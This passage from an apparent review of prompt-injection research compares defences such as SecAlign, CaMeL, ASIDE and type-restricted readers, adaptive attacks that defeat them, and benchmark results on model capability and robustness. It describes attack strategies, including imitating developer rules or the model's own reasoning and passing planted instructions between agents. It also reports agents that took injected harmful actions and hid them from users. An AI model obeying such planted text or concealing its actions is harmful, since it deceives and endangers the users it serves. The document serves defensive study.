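In the earlier example with costs, the assistant's best option without checking was to refuse, at an average of $49.50 per email. Suppose it asks the user instead, which takes $2 of her time, and she never refuses a real accountant but wrongly approves 5% of the frauds. The average cost falls to $2 + 0.01 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $12. Asking is well worth it for invoices, but not for meeting confirmations, where always confirming costs only $1.

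A digital signature can prove that a message came from the accountant's account, but not that the accountant is telling the truth or that nobody has broken into the account. If the message says that a client is about to leave, the assistant may have no record to check that against. Even if the assistant knows all the facts, people may reasonably disagree about whether it should have acted on them without asking.

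When checking isn't possible, the system around the assistant can reduce the harm from being fooled. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it limits how much the worker can pay out. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does. That is compatible with the theorem, because such a model might spot inconsistencies that others miss or think of a better check, but it still couldn't tell apart two situations that gave it exactly the same evidence.

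The same approach could work for the invoices. If the assistant could send only copies with the bank details removed, and this reduced the loss from a theft to $1,000, always sending them would cost an average of $10 per email. That is less than the cost of refusing, or even of asking the user, although the assistant would know no more about who had requested the invoices.

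## Reading text while denying it authority, and what that costs

An assistant that never opened the user's email couldn't be hijacked by instructions in it, but it also couldn't summarise her inbox. People who call prompt injection unavoidable sometimes mean that every defence involves a milder form of this trade-off, so that a model can resist embedded instructions only by understanding or doing less. Testing that claim requires measuring both the attack success rate and the utility for each defence, where utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the defence in place.

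Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text, or change how the model represents that text. They can also leave the model unchanged and restrict the actions that the text can trigger.

### Training a model to answer only the user

Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It trains a model to put the developer's rules first, then the user's message, then outside material, when they conflict. This didn't stop even existing attacks, which Narisetty and colleagues report scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini.

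StruQ uses just two roles, one for the user's request and one for outside data. It fine-tunes models to respond only to the request, using examples with instructions hidden in the data.

SecAlign also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, explain the method with a request for a recipe. The data names the dish, an omelette, and then asks an unrelated question about the origins of yoga. The good response is an omelette recipe and the bad one is an answer about yoga. Training adjusts the model to reduce

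loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(recipe) / p₀(recipe) ) − log( p(yoga) / p₀(yoga) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a response, and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely than it was before training and the yoga answer becomes less likely. The recipe comes from a model that wasn't given the yoga question, so the training rewards answering as if that question weren't there.

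*SecAlign* (2024), which introduced the method, lists preserved utility among its main advantages. Some of the same researchers later found a large loss of utility when they applied the method to a bigger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested that model as an agent. Meta-SecAlign is their repaired version of the method.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
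| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Web browsing: tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Web browsing: attacks that succeeded | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

In the SecAlign column, the agent has perfect security on AgentDojo but does almost nothing. This is the result of a flaw in the training examples rather than an extreme case of the trade-off between security and usefulness. The examples always put the stray question at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw, whoever had written it. On AgentDojo the last instruction was often the user's request, and the model returned an empty reply.

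Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the stray questions at the start of the data instead. It also uses good and bad responses from the model about to be trained, whereas SecAlign used an older model's. With the second change in place, moving the questions raised AgentDojo utility from 15.5% to 84.5%.

Robust training doesn't generally make agents more capable, despite the 84.5%. The undefended Llama often failed to produce a working tool call or got stuck repeating one, and the training happened to fix this, for reasons Chen and colleagues couldn't identify. In three other models, utility fell by one or two percentage points, or one or two of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. For Qwen3.6-27B, utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

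The researchers also tested whether the models could treat an instruction as text. They gave each model 804 one-sentence instructions and asked it to rewrite them more concisely without carrying them out. The undefended Llama paraphrased correctly 19.8% of the time, and Meta-SecAlign 78.9%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ignoring embedded instructions required understanding them less.

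### Attackers who adapt

A defence that barely reduces a model's general ability must also work to count as evidence that susceptibility is avoidable, and those low attack success rates came from tests with fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers that could revise their texts, including search programs, models trained to attack, and more than 500 people in an online contest. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

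Nasr and colleagues defeated StruQ in every case they tried. Against Meta-SecAlign, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%. The successful attacks often imitated the developer's rules, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking largely by style.

Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Only training that kept searching for new attacks against the current model gave meaningful protection. SecPO, a later model by some of the researchers who built Meta-SecAlign, applies adversarial training to prompt injection, and it held up far better against persistent attackers. OpenAI has done something similar on a larger scale, and *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the automated attacker, trained through self-play, that it used to harden GPT-5.6.

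The evidence from training suggests that robustness does not generally require a loss of utility. SecAlign's enormous loss of utility came from a fixable mistake, and SecPO gained a great deal of robustness with almost no measured loss. Neither result shows that the last few per cent of attacks could be stopped with as little loss.

### What the reward leaves out

The benchmarks may not have measured other drawbacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared the undefended Llama with a model they call SecAlign-70B, though they cite the work on Meta-SecAlign for it. Each model acted as an email assistant that could send messages when appropriate, such as when the user had authorised it.

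The test used 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. The neutral version contained no such claim, though it might mention that an automatic reply would be fine. The user asked for either a summary or replies.

| What the user asked for | Email | Llama replied | SecAlign-70B replied |
|---|---|---|---|
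| A summary | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| A summary | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The assistant should never have replied to the email when the user wanted only a summary. Llama replied about half the time, and the model trained to resist injection replied much more often. The false claim of authority had only a small effect on either model. Both seem to have treated an email that invites a reply as a reason to send one, whatever the user had asked for.

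Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught the model to resist only certain patterns of text, or that it was based on a simpler setting in which outside text should never lead to action. The training may instead have made the model more likely to use tools in general, since it had also fixed Llama's failed tool calls. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

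In a second test, the user asked for a summary of emails and an alert about anything suspicious. The emails contained 4,300 injections written by people. Neither model sent an email in response to any of them, but Llama flagged 89.8% and SecAlign-70B only 54.6%.

This loss is to be expected given the reward. The good response to the omelette request never mentions the question about yoga, so the model gets no credit for pointing it out. OpenAI and Anthropic want their assistants to notice an embedded instruction and take it into account, which is a different skill from answering as though it were absent.

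The user has lost something useful, but the paraphrase test suggests that this isn't because the model understands less. Developers could instead reward a response that gives the recipe and mentions the stray question. It's unclear whether that would keep the attack rate as low, since a model has to keep track of an instruction to discuss it.

### Marking the data inside the model

A model trained on good and bad responses has to work out from the markers around a piece of text whether it is data. ASIDE, introduced by Zverev and colleagues, puts that information into every data token by rotating the token's embedding, so that each pair of numbers (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

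A rotation can be reversed, so it destroys no information about the word. There is no obvious reason why a model trained on rotated text should understand it less well, and the results are mostly consistent with this. Across six models, utility on two benchmarks stayed close to that of standard versions with the same training. The exception was Mistral 7B, which did worse on one benchmark and slightly better on the other.

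The label also remained detectable throughout the model, with a simple classifier telling instructions from data perfectly at the first layer and almost as well at later ones. An earlier design, ISE, shifted data embeddings by a learned amount instead of rotating them. Its separation was also perfect at first, but by the later layers it was no clearer than in a standard model, and ISE did little to improve security.

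How much the rotation helped against attacks depended on the model. On one benchmark it cut attack success against Qwen3 8B from 45.3% to 7.6%, although the first figure varied widely between training runs. Against Llama 2 7B, attack success rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. The tests used only fixed attacks in single exchanges, so they don't show how well the design would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

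The argument that instructions and data are inseparable starts from the fact that a word has the same embedding whoever wrote it. ASIDE shows that a model can embed instructions and data differently and remain about as useful, so understanding doesn't require a shared embedding. But the separate embedding only marks which text is data, and the model still has to learn not to act on that text. The software also has to assign each token's role beforehand, which is easy for an email program that treats every email as data and harder for a chatbot whose user pastes in a mixture of instructions and data.

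### One model plans, another reads

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) develops Willison's idea of giving one model the power to act and having another read the untrusted text. It doesn't rely on any model to resist embedded instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but not the emails. It writes a short program, which ordinary software then runs. When the program has to interpret outside text, it calls a second model, the reader, which has no tools.

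If the user asks for a summary of her inbox, the program might look like this:

```
emails  = read_inbox()
summary = reader("Summarise these emails", emails)
show_user(summary)
```

The program's second line passes the stranger's email to the reader. Even if the email fully controls the reader's output, the reader can't send anything, and the program has no step that sends the invoices. The stranger can only corrupt the summary, for example by inserting a claim that the user's accountant urgently needs the invoices at a new address. The user might then send them herself.

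Now suppose the user asks the assistant to send the invoices to the address in her accountant's latest email:

```
emails  = read_inbox()
address = reader("Find the accountant's new address", emails)
send_email(address, invoices)
```

This time the stranger can succeed without changing the program. If he gets the reader to mistake his address for the accountant's, the assistant follows the user's plan exactly and sends him the invoices.

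CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case in a formal language. The address comes from an untrusted email, so it stays marked as untrusted wherever the program passes it. The subject and body pass a check for trusted values, and a theorem guarantees that no change to the untrusted email could have altered them. The policy might then require the user to confirm any untrusted address.

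An ordinary agent couldn't use this check. Once a single model has read the emails, anything it writes might depend on them, so none of it would count as trusted.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind CaMeL guards against succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The overhead can be much greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports 456,105 output tokens on 17 tasks with CaMeL and 13,120 without it, though the defended runs allowed five tries at each task.

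CaMeL's protection lasts only as long as the software tracks the labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The first agent fetched the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email them to an outsider. The second, a coordinator, included the summary in its request to the third, which sent messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

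The researchers fixed this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% when the agents also had separate channels. The design with separate channels completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest of the five models tested. If understanding itself caused the loss, it would be odd for models that understand more to lose less.

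Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested designs of this kind almost entirely against fixed attacks. They ran one adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used a small model and one handmade attack. A guarantee about which steps a program can contain doesn't depend on the attacks anyone has tried, but the policies and labels around it may still have gaps.

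### Letting a number through

An assistant that arranges meetings has to choose its next step based on someone's reply. If its planner learns nothing about the reply, it can only keep proposing times. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the model that reads the text send the model that acts a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list the designer wrote in advance. No single value of these types can carry a command, but a long enough series of numbers could spell one out, so they also limit the length of any list it returns.

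In the meeting example, the reading model converts a reply saying that Friday at three would suit into the value "Friday 15:00". The acting model checks this against the user's calendar and either books the meeting or proposes other times. If the other person instead demands a copy of the calendar, the reading model can't pass the demand on, because none of the values it can choose from expresses it.

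| Agent | Tasks completed: undefended | Defended | Attacks that succeeded: undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing, because a few values gave them all the information they needed. The shopping agent, for example, received each customer review as two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance.

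The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often. Its reader could pass on only the bug's category, the likely size of the repair, and the relevant files and lines. People explain in ordinary sentences what a program does and what it should do, and much of that explanation didn't fit this format. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find even this set of values.

The stranger can also still try to get the reader to return any value on the list, so a dishonest review might get a 10, and a false claim that a manager approved a refund might produce a "yes". Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prevent this kind of deception, but they do confine the stranger to options the designer has already considered. This limits him much more when the options are meeting times than when one of them is "pay".

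Some tasks don't need text written by outsiders. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that hides the parts of a web page that outsiders can write. An agent can still filter a shop's products for pink shirts. If the user asks about the reviews, the agent has to question a separate model that reads them and can give only restricted answers. The extra step and the restricted answers therefore affect only tasks that need the hidden text.

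### Instructions that the user wants followed

AgentDojo favors designs that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change. Each also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first.

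CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan were much less useful on these tasks, because the plan didn't include the necessary steps. Some filters that screen outside text for injections couldn't tell helpful instructions from hostile ones, and agents using them completed almost nothing. Li and colleagues conclude that nearly every defence they tested was either too insecure or too restrictive for real use.

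Suppose the user tells her assistant to do whatever the accountant asks in the latest email. CaMeL's planner can't write the program because the steps are in an email it isn't allowed to see. CaMeL's reader can understand the email and could list every step for the user to approve. The task fails only because the email has no authority to add steps to the plan.

For tasks like this one, the tradeoff is real, but it holds by definition. If the user wants an outside document to decide what happens, no system can do that while denying the document any authority. Denying it authority means the user can't delegate the decision to it, and a more intelligent system wouldn't restore that ability.

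In bug fixing, by contrast, the user wants the bug report treated as information for the repair, not as instructions. The reader understands the report, but the model that makes the repair receives only the form, so it understands less than it would in an undefended system. This is the best example of a defense that gains robustness by reducing understanding. But the loss comes from one particular way of guaranteeing robustness, which is to keep free text away from the model that acts. With SecPO, a single model reads everything and acts, but some attacks will succeed.

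A system can also use text as information without following the instructions in it. Shkolnikov has a model reduce each outside document to plain factual statements before it answers, while separate software controls any actions. In one example, a web page contains both a command and the fact that the Sydney Opera House offers guided tours. The system mentions the tours, attributes the information to a web source and ignores the command. Across the tests, the method raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94% and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 4%.

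The user can also recover some of the lost power to delegate. She could list the requests she will accept from her accountant, such as asking for a document or booking a meeting. The reader would then report which of these, if any, the email contains, and the mail program's records would show whether it came from the accountant's account. Everything else would go to the user.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a similar proposal, based on web browsers. A browser runs code that arrives from other sites while a page is open, but it restricts what that code may do. Agents need the same arrangement for new instructions, but the paper identifies two obstacles. The source of an instruction is often hard to establish, whereas a script usually comes from an explicit web address. The barriers around an instruction are also probabilistic at best, because they depend on how a model has learned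 to behave.

Even with a strict barrier, the user would still have to decide how much to delegate. Anyone who broke into the accountant's email account could make every request on the list, so it should contain only requests the user could tolerate a thief making.

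## Whether more capable models are harder to steer

If a company gives the inbox assistant a more capable model, the stranger might find the assistant easier to steer, because it can follow instructions that the old model would have misread. He might instead find it harder to steer, because it is better at recognizing that he has no right to ask for the invoices.

More capable models probably get better both at following embedded instructions and at recognizing which ones to ignore. Whether they are harder to steer depends on which skill improves faster and on what else the developer changes. A newer model may be larger, reason for longer before it acts, have had more training against attacks and run behind better filters. A lower attack success rate doesn't show which of these was responsible.

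### When larger models did worse

Early evidence suggested that larger models were more susceptible to embedded instructions. McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and described the winning entries in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). One entry tested prompt injection by asking models to repeat sentences exactly, including one that contained an instruction. Larger models were more likely to follow the instruction instead of repeating it.

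Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 with BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material. Attacks tended to succeed more often against the models that people rated as more capable.

A weak model may fail to carry out an injected task, as Gemma-2B seems to have done in the tests by Zverev and colleagues. So a model needs some understanding to be susceptible. But the effect of greater ability should level off once a model can follow almost any short instruction. Further gains then give an attacker little extra to exploit, while the model's judgement about whom to obey can still improve.

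By 2026 the pattern had reversed, and more capable models were less susceptible, at least to simple attacks. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had models grade 72 student essays and 72 research papers, with and without a hidden instruction to award full marks. Over roughly 40,000 trials, the instructions raised the scores given by GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 percentage points on average. For three frontier models, the average rise was 2.6 points.

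Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception. A long, forceful instruction at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper raised its scores by more than 10 points. The frontier models mentioned the hidden instruction to the user in only 1.4% of trials.

The grading study compares old, small models with new, large ones, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Its attacks were also deliberately plain, and developers have had years to train models against attacks of that kind.

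### Size on its own

Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ in little else. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied families of models ranging from about 7 million to 14 billion parameters.

Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) ran their early experiments in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* on the Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data. They adapted each model to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. An attacker then added ten tokens to the end of the text, chosen to make the model give the wrong answer. Adding ten tokens to a spam message doesn't stop it from being spam, so it is easy to tell when an attack has worked.

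Among Pythia models not trained against attacks, larger ones tended to be slightly more robust. But starting from a slightly earlier version of the same model, or changing a random seed, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. The 2025 paper, which covers more model families and tasks, concludes that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

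Size made a clearer difference once the researchers trained the models on attacks. They started with 2,000 ordinary examples. In each round, they attacked the model, added 200 of the attacked texts with the correct answers to the training data, and trained it again. Larger models learned from fewer examples. When the task was to classify film reviews and the attacker searched three times as long as in training, the attack success rate levelled off at around 50% for the smaller models. For the larger models, it fell to 50% after three rounds and below 20% after ten.

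The larger models also coped better with unfamiliar attacks. Some models trained only on attacks that used random tokens, then faced tokens an attacker had chosen by careful search. Only the larger ones gained much protection from the training. Howe and colleagues suggest that these models had learned something more abstract, such as ignoring a suspicious ending.

In the 2025 paper, Howe and colleagues find that larger models gain more robustness per training example but less per unit of computing power, because each example takes more computing to train on. Attackers can also use more computing power, and their success rose smoothly when they did, even against the trained models. For every model studied, extra computing helped the attacker more than the defender. Howe and colleagues say the trend across sizes might still give defenders the advantage in the long run.

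These experiments are the best evidence about the effect of model size, but their attacks contained no instructions. They therefore couldn't test the main reason to expect more capable models to be more susceptible, which is that they can understand, and so obey, more of the instructions they encounter. Classifiers also have no tools and no user whose wishes they must weigh against a stranger's.

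### Thirteen models and 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to steer agents built on 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to summarize her urgent emails, and the attacker controls a marketing email in her inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply also gave no sign of it.

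About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be more robust, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3).

Capability may still make a difference. By a standard calculation, a correlation of −0.31 among 13 models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the effect could be a strong benefit or a modest harm. But the data do show that capability isn't the main influence on robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

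Within the Claude family, the order matched capability. But an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it in its reply, and the models differed in both. The last column of this table is an estimate of how often the agent took the harmful action, calculated by dividing the success rate by the share of harmful actions that the reply concealed.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmful actions that the reply concealed | Estimated rate of harmful actions |
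|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |

Attackers succeeded about 2.6 times as often against Haiku as against Opus, but Haiku took the harmful action only about 1.5 times as often as Opus. Much of the difference in attack success comes from what the models told the user afterwards.

The competition also tests whether models that understand text better have weaknesses of their own. If they did, we would expect some attacks to work on strong models and fail on weak ones, because the weak ones wouldn't understand them. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 usually worked on the other models too, with success rates between 44% and 81% for each model. The attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the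 weaker models, never worked on Opus.

This isn't conclusive, since 44 attacks are few and participants could adapt one model's attacks for another.

Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model, so participants kept finding attacks that worked. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant who found a good attack could score again by changing it slightly. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

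### Fifteen tries at a newer model

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition. The benchmark contains 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

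| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of 15 attempts on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, the probability of at least one success would be

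1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ = 0.38

But the measured figure is 20.0%, about half that. Other tests show the same gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes the earlier Gray Swan benchmark that produced the results for Claude Opus 4.5. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested while operating a computer through its screen.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
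|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never worked on Sol in 22 of the 28 scenarios but worked 14.5% of the time in the other six. The average success rate for one attempt would be 3.1%. At least one of fifteen attempts would succeed about 90% of the time in those six scenarios and never in the rest, for an average of 19%. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but it must be uneven in roughly this way.

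If a user's assistant does something the model handles well, the stranger could send hundreds of emails without success. But the average greatly understates the risk to a user in one of the weak scenarios, and a stranger who can choose his target will look for such a user.

The calculation also leaves out adaptive attackers, because the benchmark draws its attempts from a fixed collection.

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, resisted attacks much better than Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol, on an enlarged benchmark of 1,810 attacks. Sol's rate had been 20.0% on the smaller collection. Because scores depend so much on the choice of attacks, Astra's 8.5% can't fairly be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%.

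Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer still. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. This tests whether a model refuses its user's request, which is a different skill from ignoring instructions embedded in the material it reads. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to include a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, Gemini 4 Carbon is unusually robust, though not immune.

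Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge tested 24 models for several kinds of misbehaviour, not just prompt injection. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the least resistant. Terra isn't part of OpenAI's most capable line.

### Four models and three kinds of work

If capability protected models in general, the more capable model should resist embedded instructions better in every kind of task. Anthropic tested four Claude models on coding, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. Sonnet is a cheaper line than Opus and Mythos. The figures show the share of attacks that succeeded when the models could reason first and had no external safeguards.

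| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Mythos 5 was about as robust as Opus 5 at coding, but browser attacks on it succeeded eight times as often as those on Opus 5 and 32 times as often as those on Sonnet 5. Yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, Mythos 5 was more robust than Sonnet 5. A single number for a model's robustness can therefore be very misleading.

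Newer models in the same line don't always improve either. VentureBeat reports that attacks in the same 129 browser environments succeeded only 5.9% of the time against Mythos Preview, an earlier model. In OpenAI's tests of known attacks on apps connected to a model, robustness fell by a smaller amount, from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-5.5.

These reversals count against both predictions in their simple form. Mythos 5's results are hard to explain if better reading automatically brings better judgement. Opus 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8 on every test Anthropic ran, which is hard to explain if better reading makes models more obedient.

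The coding column probably overstates how well the newer models resist attacks. The automated attacker in that test was trained against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then used it on the latest ones. Some of the improvement since Opus 4.8 may be due only to the attacker not having been trained against the newer models.

### Reasoning before acting

Many models can write out their reasoning before they act, which developers call thinking. This gives a model a chance to check whether a stranger who requests invoices is entitled to them. Developers can often switch thinking on or off, so its effect is easier to study than the effect of model size.

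In the rerun of the competition's attacks, 30% succeeded against Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without. Participants had chosen some of these attacks because they beat the version with thinking, so the comparison may understate the benefit of thinking. The Claude results are less consistent.

| Model and task | Attacks that succeeded: with thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
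| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Opus 4.8, browsing | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 4.30% |

With thinking enabled, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less than half as often when it was coding but nearly twice as often when it was browsing. Thinking made little difference for Opus 5 in either setting. In the grading study, the hidden instructions had no practically important effect on GPT-5.2 whether its reasoning was off or set to low, so there was little for reasoning to improve.

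What a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. Dong and colleagues made agents far more robust by starting their reasoning with a passage about injected instructions. A model that thinks only about how to finish its task may use the extra time to justify following injected instructions. The email assistant that mistook a forged reply for its user's made that mistake in its reasoning.

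Attackers can also exploit reasoning directly. The most successful strategy in the competition was to write text that imitated the model's own thoughts, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. This looks like the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. But most of the competition's models had thinking switched off, so the result doesn't show how well the strategy works on a model that is producing its own thoughts.

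### Training against attacks

Developers can also train a model on the attacks that worked against its predecessors. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, imitating the model's thoughts worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In between, OpenAI had trained its models against GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Sol is also more capable, but general improvement is unlikely to explain such a large drop on one attack.

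Anthropic's cheaper line changed even more. VentureBeat reports that attacks in the browser test succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 stayed close to 30%, so greater capability alone doesn't explain Sonnet 5's resistance. Anthropic may have trained Sonnet 5 differently for browsing.

Training helps most against attacks that resemble the training examples. In OpenAI's tests with attacks from GPT-Red, Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which includes attacks that people wrote, it fell by a factor of only three. Both are large improvements, but an attacker can write an email unlike anything GPT-Red would produce.

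OpenAI's own tests also show that a newer generation isn't automatically safe at every level. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, only slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra.

More capable models also make better attackers. GPT-Red persuaded Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office, to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* that the commonly used robustness tests had already become too easy to show further progress in its latest models. A model can therefore improve every year on a fixed test and still become more vulnerable if attackers improve faster.

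### Safeguards outside the model

A product's attack success rate also depends on the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's strongest set, called auto mode, scans incoming material for injections and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous actions. In the browser test, it lowered the success rate from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5. With auto mode on, both models' rates were almost the same as Sonnet 5's.

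Some safeguards are less effective. In an earlier Anthropic comparison of safeguards for a version of Claude that works inside the Chrome browser, the old ones lowered the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Safeguards make it difficult to compare models from different companies. Anthropic tested its own models on Gray Swan's benchmark without extra safeguards, but tested other companies' models as released to the public, with any built-in protection. OpenAI's figure for Astra comes from a version with safeguards. A user who wants to know whether her invoices are safe needs results for the whole product, but finding out whether capability made a model harder to steer requires results for the model without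 safeguards.

### What a scaling law would need

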